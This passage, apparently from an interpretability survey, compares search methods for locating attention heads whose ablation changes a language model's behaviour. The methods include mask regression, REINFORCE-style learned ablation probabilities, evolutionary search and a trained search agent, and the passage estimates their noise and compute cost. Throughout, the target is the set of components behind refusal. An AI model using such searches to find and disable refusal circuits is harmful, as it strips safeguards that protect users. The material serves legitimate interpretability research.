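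*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) instead uses an interval based on the normal distribution, with half-width zσ/√t, where the constant z sets the confidence level. With z = 1.645, the same head would need only 11 samples. The shorter interval is risky for backup components, because their drops are nearly always zero and occasionally very large. If truncation ends every order after a tenth of the heads, a head's backup will already be missing in about one sample in 20. There is a 57% chance that 11 samples include no such case. If they include none, the standard deviation is zero, the interval shrinks to a point, and the algorithm discards the head. The R term in the Bernstein bound prevents the interval from shrinking this way.

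### Backup pairs and the ablation rate

Random masks sometimes ablate both members of a backup pair, which a sweep never does. Suppose each mask ablates each component independently with probability α, the ablation rate. With enough masks, the regression weight wᵢ approaches the average effect of ablating i over random ablations of the other components. For an OR gate whose joint ablation lowers the score by Δ, ablating one member matters only if the other is also ablated, so each member's weight is αΔ. For an AND gate, ablating one member matters only if the other is intact, so each weight is (1 − α)Δ. The table applies these formulas to 1,024 heads and a joint drop of 0.90.

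| Ablation rate | Heads ablated | A given pair ablated together | Weight in an OR gate | Weight in an AND gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 51 | 1 mask in 400 | 0.045 | 0.855 |
| 10% | 102 | 1 mask in 100 | 0.090 | 0.810 |
| 25% | 256 | 1 mask in 16 | 0.225 | 0.675 |
| 50% | 512 | 1 mask in 4 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

At an ablation rate of 5%, 2,000 masks ablate a given backup pair about five times. The pair matters as much to the behaviour as the AND gate, but its members get weights 19 times smaller and can easily rank below heads with modest effects. For three heads that back each other up, only one mask in 8,000 ablates all three. Checking the fitted model on held-out masks helps little, because those masks seldom ablate the whole group either.

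Raising the masking rate makes backup heads easier to detect, but with hundreds of heads missing, the regression weights may only show which heads a badly damaged model needs to function. The best rate is probably the highest one at which the model still answers harmless questions almost normally. An investigator can find this rate by scoring a few dozen random masks at each of several rates before the main search.

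The Shapley value averages the effect over all rates from 0 to 1, so there is no need to choose one. This gives each member of the OR gate a value of 0.45. But half of that average comes from models with more than half their components missing. Held and Yang's truncation limits the average to rates below one half, which lowers the value to 0.225.

Using too few masks can also produce a nonzero weight for a component that does nothing. Suppose A and B in the five-component network are perfect backups for each other, so the score is 0.05 if both are ablated and 0.95 otherwise. With the same eight masks as before, the regression gives A and B weights of 0.45 each, a clear improvement on the zeros from a sweep. But it also gives D, which does nothing, a weight of −0.45, as if D worked against the behaviour.

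The error arises because these masks ablate D exactly when they ablate one of A and B but not the other. The fitted model reproduces all eight scores perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the fit. A new mask that ablates A, B and D would reveal it, because the model predicts a score of 0.50 and the true score is 0.05. Fitting to all 32 possible masks would give D a weight of zero. Larger random samples weaken these chance correlations, but some will remain among half a million pairs of heads.

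### Measuring interactions directly

The additive model's error depends on how strongly components interact. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured these interactions in GPT-2 small. They replaced the outputs of two components with those from an altered prompt, such as one with "he" instead of "she", and recorded the change in a measure of gender bias. They then subtracted the changes caused by replacing each component alone. The result is zero if the two effects add up.

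For pairs among 36 attention heads, the deviations ran from about −0.0004 to 0.0048. The largest deviation is less than 5% of the 0.105 change in the measure produced by the strongest single head in the model. For pairs of whole MLP layers, tested on a different set of prompts, the deviations ran from about −37 to 11. Yan and colleagues conclude that linear approximations don't hold in general and that MLP neurons behave much less additively than heads.

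The scale of the measure may account for part of this difference. The measure is the ratio of two probabilities after the intervention, divided by the same ratio before it, minus 1. If two interventions each triple the ratio and their effects multiply, each scores 2 alone but together they score 8, which is 4 more than the sum. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects would add up exactly. Yan and colleagues also found that the measure grows almost exponentially with the number of neurons in the set, as it would if effects multiplied. A refusal rate has a similar problem because it can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. Log-odds are therefore often a better score for a regression. Shah and colleagues similarly used a margin instead of accuracy.

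Small interactions between heads can still add up over a large set. Yan and colleagues compared the top k heads from a sweep with k heads from forward selection. In GPT-2 small, the results were close, at 0.108 and 0.111 with 10% of the heads and 0.114 and 0.120 with 40%. In GPT-2 medium, on another set of prompts, the gap grew from 0.017 (0.191 and 0.208) to 0.032 (0.205 and 0.237).

In Llama-3.2-1B, adding more of the top-ranked heads made the result worse on one data set, from 0.450 with 10% of the heads to 0.366 with 40%. Forward selection took too long to run there for comparison, but a mask trained by gradient descent reached 2.449 with 40%. A ranking method that works in one model may therefore fail badly in another.

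An investigator who suspects interactions can add them to the regression:

R(m) ≈ b − Σ wᵢmᵢ − Σ vᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ.

Each vᵢⱼ estimates the excess drop Iᵢⱼ from the pair tests. For 1,024 heads, these pair terms add 523,776 unknowns, far more than least squares could determine from any practical number of masks. The fit is possible only if we assume that nearly all interactions are zero.

ProxySPEX (2025) relies on an assumption of this kind. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the scores of random masks, then reads the strongest interactions off the trees. Trees suit this task because one branch can represent A and B both being missing. The method also assumes that components with a strong joint effect usually have some effect separately. An OR gate meets this condition if the masks ablate enough components, because each member then has a clear weight of its own. The paper applies the method to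 interactions between attention heads and between parts of a prompt. However, no method can use a sparsity assumption to recover a pair that the masks never ablate together.

A shortlist makes the problem much smaller. Suppose the first regression leaves 30 candidate heads. New masks can then ablate each of the 30 with probability one half and leave the rest of the model intact. Each mask ablates only 15 heads on average, and each pair is ablated together in a quarter of the masks. The regression now has 30 weights, 435 interactions and an intercept, and 2,000 masks are comfortably enough to estimate them. The fitted formula predicts the score for any combination of the 30 heads without running the model again, so it can be used to search for the smallest set that brings the predicted score below τ.

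The shortlist should be generous, because backup heads rank low in the first regression. If only one member of a backup pair is on the shortlist, the second regression cannot detect the pair. The predicted set is only a candidate until the investigator ablates it and scores the real model. If much of the behaviour survives, the investigator can repeat the first regression with that set ablated in every mask, so that backups of its members show their full effect.

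## Learned mask distributions, evolutionary search and trained search agents

The regressions in the previous section ablate every component at the same fixed rate. A search can instead give each component its own ablation probability and adjust the probabilities as scores come in, so that components that seem to matter appear in the masks increasingly often. Evolutionary search keeps a small collection of good masks and varies them. A third approach trains an agent on many behaviours so that it learns a general procedure for deciding what to ablate next.

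### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let pᵢ be the probability that a mask ablates component i, independently of the other components. The probability P(m) of drawing a particular mask m is then a product with one factor per component, pᵢ if m ablates it and 1 − pᵢ if m leaves it intact. The expected score is

J(p) = Σ P(m)R(m),

where the sum runs over all masks. In a search for a necessary set, the aim is to make J as low as possible. An average can't be lower than the lowest score in it, so allowing probabilities between 0 and 1 creates no false solutions that beat every real mask.

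To lower J, the investigator needs to know how it changes with each pᵢ. The probabilities affect how often each mask comes up, but they don't affect the score of any given mask, so only P(m) has a derivative. That derivative equals P(m) times the derivative of ln P(m), which gives

∂J/∂pᵢ = Σ R(m) ∂P(m)/∂pᵢ = E[R(m)(mᵢ − pᵢ)/(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))].

This is the score-function estimator, which reinforcement learning researchers call REINFORCE. (In statistics, "score" means the derivative of a log-probability, not R(m).) The formula contains R(m) but not its derivative, so the investigator doesn't have to backpropagate through the model. R(m) can be any number, including a judge's numerical verdict on generated text.

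In practice, the investigator draws and scores some masks. For component i, they multiply each score by 1/pᵢ if the mask ablates i and by −1/(1 − pᵢ) if it doesn't, then average the results. The table shows four masks over two components, with invented scores and both probabilities set to 0.5.

| Ablated | Score | Term for A | Term for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.94 | −1.88 | −1.88 |
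| A | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.90 | −1.80 | +1.80 |
| A and B | 0.48 | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| Average | | −0.43 | −0.03 |

Raising A's probability lowers the expected score steeply, while raising B's barely changes it. With a step size of 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.715 for A and 0.515 for B, and the search samples the next masks from these.

The derivative is the average score with i ablated minus the average score with i intact, which is the regression weight wᵢ with its sign reversed. A single step therefore gives no more information than a regression. Repeating the step helps because changing the probabilities also changes the other components' apparent effects. In the OR gate from the previous section, for example, each member's effect grows from 0.045 to 0.45 as both probabilities rise from 5% to one half. In an AND gate, as one member's probability approaches 1, the effect of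 the other approaches zero, and the search can drop that other member.

### Reducing the variance

The estimator is correct on average, but single estimates are extremely noisy. Suppose pᵢ is 0.05, scores are near 0.9, and ablating head i lowers the score by 0.05 on average. A mask that ablates the head contributes about 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the average, and a mask that leaves it intact contributes about −0.95. These terms must nearly cancel to give a derivative of −0.05. The variance of one term is roughly 0.9²/(0.05 × 0.95), or 17, so reaching a standard error of 0.025 requires 17/0.025², or about 27,000, masks.

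Most of this noise comes from the size of the scores, which carries no information about the head. Subtracting a baseline b, such as the average score, from every R(m) removes it. The multipliers 1/pᵢ and −1/(1 − pᵢ) average to zero over random masks, so subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected estimate. If the remaining variation in the score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of one term falls to 0.1²/(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.21, and about 340 masks are enough. Both mask counts ignore the head's own effect, and including it changes them to about 25,000 without the baseline and 400 with it.

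The same 340 masks give an estimate of every head's effect at once. But among 1,024 heads with no effect on the score, about 23 would appear by chance to lower it by 0.05 or more, so the search has to take many small steps and can't rely on any single step.

The baseline for a mask must not depend on that mask. With a batch of K masks, a simple way to ensure this is a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each score with the average of the other K − 1. If four masks score 0.92, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.94, the baseline for the third is 0.92 and its difference is −0.32. Including the mask's own score in its baseline would shrink the estimate by a factor of (K − 1)/K, which halves it for a batch of two. Small batches have noisier baselines and therefore need more masks in total:

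| Baseline | Masks for a standard error of 0.025 |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 27,000 |
| The other mask in a pair | about 670 |
| The other nine in a batch of ten | about 370 |
| The true average score | about 340 |

All masks in a batch should also be tested on the same prompts. Otherwise, a mask tested on harder prompts will look more damaging than it is.

Pairs of masks that differ in only one component reduce the noise much further. The investigator draws a random mask, scores it once with head i ablated and once with head i intact, and records the difference. The mask's other ablations affect both scores, so most of their effect cancels. If the head's effect varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.03, two such pairs give a standard error of about 0.02. But each pair provides information about only one head. Two pairs for each of 1,024 heads take 4,096 masks, so this method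 is better suited to a shortlist.

### Sparsity penalties and premature answers

Minimising J alone would raise the ablation probability of every component whose removal lowers the score even slightly. The usual remedy is to add a penalty and minimise J(p) + λΣpᵢ, where Σpᵢ is the expected number of ablated components. The penalty adds exactly λ to each derivative, with no sampling noise, so a component's ablation probability rises only if ablating it lowers the expected score by more than λ.

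The penalty can rule out a backup pair before the search finds it. At a starting ablation rate of 5%, ablating either member of the OR gate above lowers the expected score by only 0.045. With λ = 0.06, both ablation probabilities fall to zero, even though ablating the pair would remove the behaviour. With λ = 0.01, both rise, each increasing the other's effect, and by the end even a penalty of 0.5 would not bring them back down. It is therefore safer to start with a small λ and raise it gradually.

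A search can also settle on an answer too early through bad luck. If a few unrepresentative batches push a head's probability to zero, later masks never ablate that head, so their scores can't correct the mistake. Once every probability is close to 0 or 1, all masks in a batch are nearly identical and their scores hardly differ from the baseline, so the search stalls whether or not it has found a good answer.

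The simplest protection is to set a minimum probability for every head. With 1,024 heads, a minimum of 0.01 adds about ten random heads to each mask, which the model can probably tolerate. Reinforcement learning often uses an entropy bonus instead, which rewards uncertainty, but a strong bonus would pull every probability towards one half and ablate hundreds of irrelevant heads. Smaller steps and several restarts from different random seeds also help. If the restarts end in different sets of heads, either there are several real solutions or the search stops too soon. Scoring the final sets on the same new prompts helps to tell which.

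To get a mask from the final probabilities, the investigator has to round them or take the k highest, and then score the result. This check is needed because heads that appeared important when sampled with random others may have less effect without them.

### Learned probabilities in large models

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this estimator in *Bypass Back-propagation* to prune language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which means removing parts to make the models smaller. They aimed to remove 30% to 50% of the parameters with as little damage as possible, so their problem resembles the search for a sufficient set. They write 1 for each part they keep and 0 for each part they remove.

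They limit the sum of the probabilities instead of using a penalty. After every step, they subtract the same number from all the probabilities and clip the results to between 0 and 1, choosing the number that brings the sum back within the limit. For example, if the limit is 1.4 and a step leads to probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, they subtract 0.1 from each. At the end, they rank the parts by probability and delete the lowest.

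The score is the pruned model's prediction error on ordinary web text. Each update uses two random masks and eight passages of 128 tokens. One run covers 120,000 passages, which takes 15,000 updates and 30,000 masks. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a run took 2.7 hours on a single GPU and used about 35 GB of memory, close to the memory needed by a pruning method that only runs the model forward.

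The baseline is a moving average of recent errors. The two newest errors enter the average before the update uses it, so each mask's own error has a weight of one tenth in its baseline. This shrinks the expected estimate by 10% but doesn't change its direction.

The next table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B after pruning heads and MLP channels. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Bonsai is the regression method mentioned earlier, and Wanda-sp is a ranking based on weights and activations that Gao and colleagues use to set the starting probabilities.

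| Method | 30% pruned | 40% pruned | 50% pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned probabilities, starting from Wanda-sp | 28.2 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| The same without a baseline | 32.5 | 61.0 | 69.5 |
| Learned probabilities, random start | 37.2 | 60.2 | 160.8 |
| Random start, pruning in steps of 5% | 31.4 | 49.9 | 86.6 |
| Bonsai | 39.0 | 69.2 | 216.9 |
| Wanda-sp alone | 49.1 | 78.5 | 206.9 |

Across ten runs, the full method's standard deviations ranged from 1.4 to 2.5, so most of these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The baseline helped in every comparison. It cut perplexity from 185.9 to 52.2 on LLaMA-2-13B with half the model pruned. Drawing three or four masks per update instead of two made little further difference.

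The starting point mattered even more at the highest pruning rate, where a random start more than doubled the perplexity. Pruning in small steps recovered most of that loss without any prior ranking. A search for refusal components could also start from a sweep, giving higher initial probabilities to heads with larger separate effects. But backup heads would then start with low probabilities, which is another reason for a floor.

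These results are good evidence that the estimator works in models of this size, but weaker evidence that it would work for refusal. Prediction error changes gradually, and almost every part of the model affects it a little, so nearly every mask provides useful information. If refusal depends on a few heads that can compensate for one another, most masks will leave the refusal rate unchanged. The log-odds that a response opens with a refusal would give the search more information than the refusal rate.

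### Evolutionary search over masks

An evolutionary search works with whole masks, so it doesn't have to treat components as independent. To find a set of k heads whose ablation lowers the score, it can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a population of random masks that each ablate k heads, and score them.
2. Select the masks with the lowest scores as parents.
3. Combine pairs of parents by taking some of the ablated heads from each (crossover).
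4. In each child, restore one random ablated head and ablate a random intact one (mutation).
5. Score the children, keep the best of parents and children as the new population, and go back to step 2.

The swap in step 4 keeps the set the same size. If the size can vary, a mutation can flip any entry of the mask, and the score must include a penalty for size.

Crossover is useful when good partial solutions are in different masks. Suppose a behaviour depends on two OR gates, one with heads A and B and the other with C and D, and disabling either gate lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.50. One parent ablates A, B and eight irrelevant heads. Another ablates C, D and eight different irrelevant heads. A child that takes ten heads at random from these twenty has a 1 in 23 chance of inheriting all four important heads and scoring about 0.05. Mutation alone is much slower, because ablating only C or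 only D as well leaves the first parent's score at 0.50, and two random swaps made together add both and keep A and B about once in 825,000 tries.

However, the population first has to find the two pairs, which is unlikely with small masks. A random mask of 10 heads out of 1,024 contains a given pair about once in 11,600 draws, while a mask of 100 heads contains it about once in 106. Starting with larger masks and shrinking them later is therefore more promising, as long as the model still works with 100 heads ablated.

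The best-documented use of evolutionary search on language models is again in compression. *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) uses it to decide which layers to remove, or how strongly to compress each one. The paper's opening example shows why rankings of single layers are unreliable. Removing one set of blocks from Llama-3-8B raised its perplexity on a standard text from 5.5 to 188, but removing those blocks and some others raised it only to 24.

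Sieberling and colleagues' method has no crossover and keeps only one parent. In each generation it makes several mutated copies, nearly always with one or two swaps, and replaces the parent only if the best copy scores better. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions. The researchers argue that crossover helps only if the population stays diverse, and that maintaining diversity uses compute-intensive evaluations on poor candidates. They reserve crossover for problems with many local optima and consider compression a smooth problem, in which small changes to the mask make small changes to the score.

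Several of their results support this view. When they removed six of sixteen pairs of neighbouring blocks, they could check all 8,008 combinations, and the search found the best one after 56 evaluations. In another test, sixteen runs with different random seeds ended in similar configurations with nearly equal perplexity. Large mutations did worse than small ones. When they removed twelve blocks from a Mistral model, perplexity was 18.1 with one swap at a time and 27.0 with fifteen at once.

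Staged selection reduces the number of tokens each generation needs. For removing blocks, Sieberling and colleagues first score 32 children on 2,048 tokens each, then score the best two again, together with the parent, on 32,768 tokens each. This takes about 15% of the tokens needed to score all 33 candidates in full. Scoring the parent again also prevents a mask that once scored well by chance from surviving indefinitely. The first stage can be very rough. In a test of a related compression task, cutting it from 1,024 tokens to 64 raised perplexity on web text only from 17.9 to 19.4. In a search for refusal components, the first stage could use log-odds, and only the last stage would need a judge.

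Sieberling and colleagues also prove a bound for when effects add up and scores have no noise. With one child per generation, the expected number of generations to find the best k of n components is at most k(n − k)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²). For 10 of 1,024 heads, the bound is about 15,700 masks, whereas a sweep solves the same problem with 1,025. Evolutionary search is therefore worth using only if components interact, in which case the bound no longer applies.

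It is unknown whether refusal is smooth enough for a search that keeps a single parent. Backup pairs create plateaus, where no single swap changes the score, and a search that accepts only strict improvements can't cross them. Accepting children that score as well as the parent would let the search drift until both members of a pair happen to be in the mask. Van Breda and Acar's evolutionary search on a formula-writing transformer usually found smaller circuits than a greedy search did, which suggests that circuit discovery has local optima worth escaping.

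Some evolutionary searches use gradients. *TraceNAS* (Malettira, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2026) evolves pruning masks with a population, crossover and mutation, but it scores each candidate by how closely its gradients match the original model's, which requires a backward pass per candidate. The same population and mutations would work with a score computed from forward passes alone.

### A search agent trained on many behaviours

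Searches that use learned probabilities or evolving masks start from scratch each time. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) asks whether an agent can learn a procedure for finding circuits and reuse it on new behaviours. The agent is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to choose actions that earn more reward. *RESCUE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to refine a mask from another method, to look for sparse circuits behind a language model's errors.

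Khadka's agent removes edges from GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000. That is too many for the agent to choose among, so a prefilter first ranks every edge by a gradient-based estimate of its effect and keeps the top 3,000. The agent learns only from forward passes of GPT-2, but the method as a whole is not gradient-free because of the prefilter.

Before each action, the agent receives a description of every candidate edge, including its estimated effect, its layers and the types of component it connects. It also receives similar information about the components, a list of the edges still in place, and six numbers that track progress, such as the current faithfulness and the share of edges left. It can then

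- cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at once,
- cut all remaining edges out of one component, or
- stop and return the current circuit.

Cuts are permanent. When the agent cuts several edges together, it picks them one at a time and recalculates its preferences after each pick. This gives it a chance to learn not to cut both members of an OR gate.

After every cut, the system overwrites the removed edges with values from a corrupted prompt and measures faithfulness f, which runs from 0 with every edge cut to 1 for the full model. The value of a circuit with k of K candidate edges left is

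Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f),

and the reward for an action is the change in Φ. The first term rewards small circuits, and the second applies a penalty when faithfulness falls below a target τ. Khadka makes λ much larger than w. With invented values of w = 1, λ = 10 and τ = 0.90, cutting 3,000 edges down to 600 at a faithfulness of 0.91 earns 0.80 in total. Going on to 300 edges at 0.85 brings the value down to 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, so the agent would have done better to stop at 600.

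Khadka trained one agent on twelve behaviours at once, four variants each of the name completion, later year and Python documentation tasks mentioned earlier in connection with ACDC. He then tested it on seven new behaviours, first frozen and then after brief extra training on each.

The table shows how many edges the agent, ACDC and a greedy selection based on the same kind of gradient estimates as the prefilter each needed to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.90. Where a method missed that target, the faithfulness it reached is in brackets. The last seven rows show the new behaviours, with results after extra training.

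| Behaviour | ACDC | Gradient estimates | Trained agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name completion | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Later year | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (0.89) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 3,000 (just under 0.90) | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |
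| Capital cities | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |

None of the three methods in the table met the target on capital cities, though a variant of the gradient estimates reached 0.92 there with 3,000 edges. On the other nine behaviours, ACDC found much smaller circuits than the agent did. Khadka acknowledges that the agent is not the most efficient method and does not find the smallest circuits, but presents it as evidence that a network can learn to discover circuits.

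The evidence for learning is fairly good. On nine of the ten behaviours, the agent's circuits were at least as faithful as equally large sets of the prefilter's top-ranked edges. Between 30% and 50% of the agent's edges ranked too low to be in those sets, and deleting them usually reduced faithfulness, so the agent was not simply copying the prefilter. On the six new behaviours for which earlier researchers had named components, its circuits contained all or nearly all of those components. Agents trained from scratch on the new behaviours ended with circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large, even though their training took more than twice as long as the first agent's extra training.

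The agent transferred less successfully without extra training. On four of the seven new behaviours (the two syllogism tasks, capital cities and multiple choice), the frozen agent's circuits reached a faithfulness of only 0.83 to 0.87.

ACDC also has the advantage in compute once training is counted. Running the trained agent on one behaviour takes about 2,500 forward passes, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC. But the extra training takes about 40,000 passes per behaviour, and the original training took about 600,000. A frozen agent would have to handle about 100 behaviours before it saved as many passes as its original training took. An agent that needs extra training for each behaviour would use more passes than ACDC even without counting the original training. An investigator who wants to study only refusal therefore has little reason to train an agent.

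The agent also can't recover an edge that the prefilter's gradient estimates have discarded. Khadka had to leave out induction, the copying of a repeated pattern, because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate edges. A search over whole attention heads might avoid this problem. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, fewer than the 3,000 edges the agent already handles, so the agent could consider all of them without a prefilter. However, each forward pass would take far more computation than one of GPT-2 small.

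### Use on refusal

A non-exhaustive search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that had located refusal components with score-function masks or an evolutionary search over masks. In the closest work, *SafeEvo* (2026) trains refusal masks with gradients, using a straight-through estimator, and Zhou and colleagues build up a set of components greedily.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) combines several tests of single components. It screens heads by their direct contribution to the output, then swaps activations between prompts and removes heads to see which later ones depend on them. In Qwen3-8B, the head that triggers refusal accounted for less than 1% of the direct contributions, so a shortlist based on those alone would probably have left it out. Random masks and evolutionary search don't need such a shortlist, because they score a head by everything that changes when it is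 missing, including its effects on later heads. For refusal, nobody has yet shown that this advantage outweighs the number of masks these methods need.

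## Sampling noise, compute cost and the choice of method

A refusal rate measured on 100 prompts is only an estimate, so a search that picks the lowest of thousands of estimates will partly be selecting masks whose rates happened to be underestimated. Testing each mask on more prompts reduces this error but leaves less compute for trying other masks. Earlier sections measured a search's compute by the number of masks it tried, and most of the worked examples treated each score as exact.

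### The error in a refusal rate

If a model refuses a share R of all prompts of some kind, and the investigator tests N of them drawn at random, the measured rate has a standard error of

SE = √(R(1 − R)/N).

For R = 0.90 and N = 100, the standard error is 0.03, so about 95% of measurements fall between 0.84 and 0.96. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. These figures assume that the prompts are independent. If the 100 prompts are 25 requests in four wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of a request alike, there are only 25 independent results and the standard error is 0.06.

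An imperfect classifier adds to the error. The correction given earlier, R = (R_obs − f)/(s − f), divides the standard error of the measured rate by s − f. The standard error of the corrected rate is 0.04 with the trained judge from that example (s = 0.93, f = 0.12) and 0.10 with the phrase matcher (s = 0.56, f = 0.04). A hundred prompts scored by phrase matching therefore give about as precise an estimate as ten scored perfectly.

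A search compares two rates, one with the mask and one without. If the two come from different prompts, their variances add. If they come from the same prompts, only the prompts whose outcome changes matter. Let b be the number that the intact model refuses and the masked model does not, and c the number that change the other way. The drop in the refusal rate is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is

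SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N.

Suppose the intact model refuses 188 of 200 prompts and the masked model refuses 176 of the same prompts, with 14 refused only by the intact model (b) and 2 only by the masked model (c). The refusal rate drops by 0.06, with a standard error of 0.020. If each model were tested on a separate set of 200 prompts and the refusal rates were the same, the standard error would be 0.028, and reducing it to 0.020 would take more than twice as many prompts.

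### The lowest of many scores

Suppose that the true refusal rate stays at 90% whichever of a model's 1,024 heads is ablated, and that each head is tested on a separate set of 100 prompts. Each head has a 0.2% chance of measuring 80% or lower, so about two of the 1,024 will. The lowest measured rate will be about 79% on average, so an investigator who reports the head with that rate will report a drop of about 11 points for a head that has no effect.

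The same noise can hide a head that matters. If ablating one other head truly lowers the rate to 85%, about 74 of the heads with no effect will also have measured rates of 85% or lower, so a shortlist of 20 could easily leave out the real one. The bias in the lowest measured rate grows slowly with the number of masks. With 10,000 masks that have no effect, roughly the number forward selection tests to pick ten heads, the lowest measured rate would be about 77% on average.

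Using the same prompts for every head removes much of this noise. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, ablating a head that has no effect reproduces the intact model's results exactly, so the search can't select that head by chance. In practice, ablating a head usually changes the outcome on a few borderline prompts. If ablating an irrelevant head changes two outcomes in a hundred on average, one in each direction, the largest apparent drop among 1,024 heads is about 5 points instead of 11. The search may still settle on heads that matter only for those particular prompts.

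A correction for multiple tests is used when testing whether each head has any effect. If a head has none, each changed prompt is equally likely to change in either direction, and a split as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur by chance 0.4% of the time. That seems convincing for a single head but not for the best of 1,024. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005%. With 100 prompts, a head can pass only if at least 16 change from refused to not refused. The Holm–Bonferroni version applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, 5%/1,023 to the next, and so on until one fails, so at least as many heads pass as under Bonferroni.

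Both versions limit the chance of even one false finding, which is stricter than a shortlist requires. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits a shortlist better because it limits the expected share of false findings.

These corrections don't fix the estimated effect size, which is still too large for any head chosen because it scored low. To correct it, the investigator has to score the selected heads again on new prompts. Testing the 20 lowest-scoring heads on 400 new prompts each takes 8,000 replies, less than a tenth of the number in the original sweep. Heads with no real effect will score about 90% again, give or take 1.5 points. The lowest of 20 such heads will still score almost 3 points too low, so if the investigator uses the second round to choose a head, the reported score should come from a third set of prompts.

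### Dropping weak candidates early

Testing every head on the same number of prompts spends most of the budget on heads that have no real chance of being selected. Successive halving starts with a few prompts per candidate, drops the worse half, doubles the number of prompts for the rest, and repeats. For example, an investigator could test 1,024 heads on 20 prompts each, then 512 on 40 new ones, 256 on 80, 128 on 160 and 64 on 320. Each round takes 20,480 replies, for a total of 102,400, the same as testing every head on 100 prompts. But the last 64 heads are tested on 620 prompts each, which cuts their standard error from 0.030 to 0.012.

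The first round may discard a head that matters for refusal. With 20 separate prompts per head, a head that lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 70% has about a 2% chance of landing in the worse half. For a head that lowers it to 85%, the chance is 26%. Testing all heads on the same prompts reduces both chances, and so does scoring the first round by the log-odds of a refusal opening.

Successive halving on single heads will discard backup heads, however many prompts each round uses. The same procedure works on whole masks because one mask can ablate both heads in a backup pair.

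### What each search costs

The next table shows the methods described so far applied to an invented model with 1,024 attention heads, ten of which matter. Every mask is tested on 100 prompts. A first-token score takes one forward pass per prompt. A judged reply takes 50, one for each token, so the last column also gives the forward passes needed for judged replies.

| Search | Masks | Forward passes with a first-token score (thousands) | Generated tokens with judged replies (millions) |
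| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group testing, 32 groups of 32 | up to 132 | 13 | 0.7 |
| Group testing with all pairs of groups | about 630 | 63 | 3.1 |
| Sweep | 1,025 | 103 | 5.1 |
| One-pass backward elimination | 1,024 | 102 | 5.1 |
| Forward selection from the best 100 heads | 1,879 | 188 | 9.4 |
| Regression on random masks | 5,000 | 500 | 25 |
| Evolutionary search | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Forward selection from all heads | 10,195 | 1,020 | 51 |
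| Learned ablation probabilities | 30,000 | 3,000 | 150 |
| Shapley sampling, 100 samples per head | 102,400 | 10,240 | 512 |

The counts for regression, evolutionary search, learned probabilities and Shapley sampling are choices, because these methods have no natural stopping point. The 5,000 masks for regression are within the range that Shah and colleagues' ratios imply. The figure of 30,000 comes from Gao and colleagues' pruning runs, and the figure of 10,000 comes from van Breda and Acar's evolutionary search. A hundred samples per head is low for Shapley values, because Ghorbani and Zou's faster version took up to several thousand for most filters.

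If the machine generates 5,000 tokens a second, generating the replies to be judged takes one second per mask. The sweep then takes 17 minutes, forward selection from all heads just under three hours, and Shapley sampling more than a day. These times exclude the judge's computation, which is 100 verdicts per mask.

Three savings change these figures considerably:

- In a sweep, everything before the ablated head's layer is the same as in the intact run. Storing those values saves about half the computation of a first-token score.
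- A pass over a 100-token prompt does far more arithmetic than a pass that adds one token. With large batches, a judged reply may therefore take only a few times as long as a first-token score, instead of 50 times as long.
- Regression needs fewer prompts per mask, because most of the variation in its data comes from the other ablated heads. If scores vary between masks with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten prompts per mask instead of 100 raise the total variance by about three quarters. The investigator can make up for that with 1.7 times as many masks and still save more than 80% of the replies, as long as different batches of masks use different prompts.

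The same reasoning applies to learned probabilities, whose estimator is noisy, but not to a greedy search, where one badly measured mask can decide the next step.

### Which circuit problems are hard

No method in the table guarantees the smallest set, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that this is unlikely to change. They classified circuit problems for multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component, and found that many are NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (here, a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size).

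The difficulty depends on whether the problem is defined as local, concerning the network's output on particular known inputs, or global, concerning its output on every possible input.

| What the search must find or decide | Local | Global |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A set of limited size whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
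| A set of limited size that controls the output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A set of limited size that meets every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives every ablation of up to k neurons | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size with one known breaking point | polynomial time | open |

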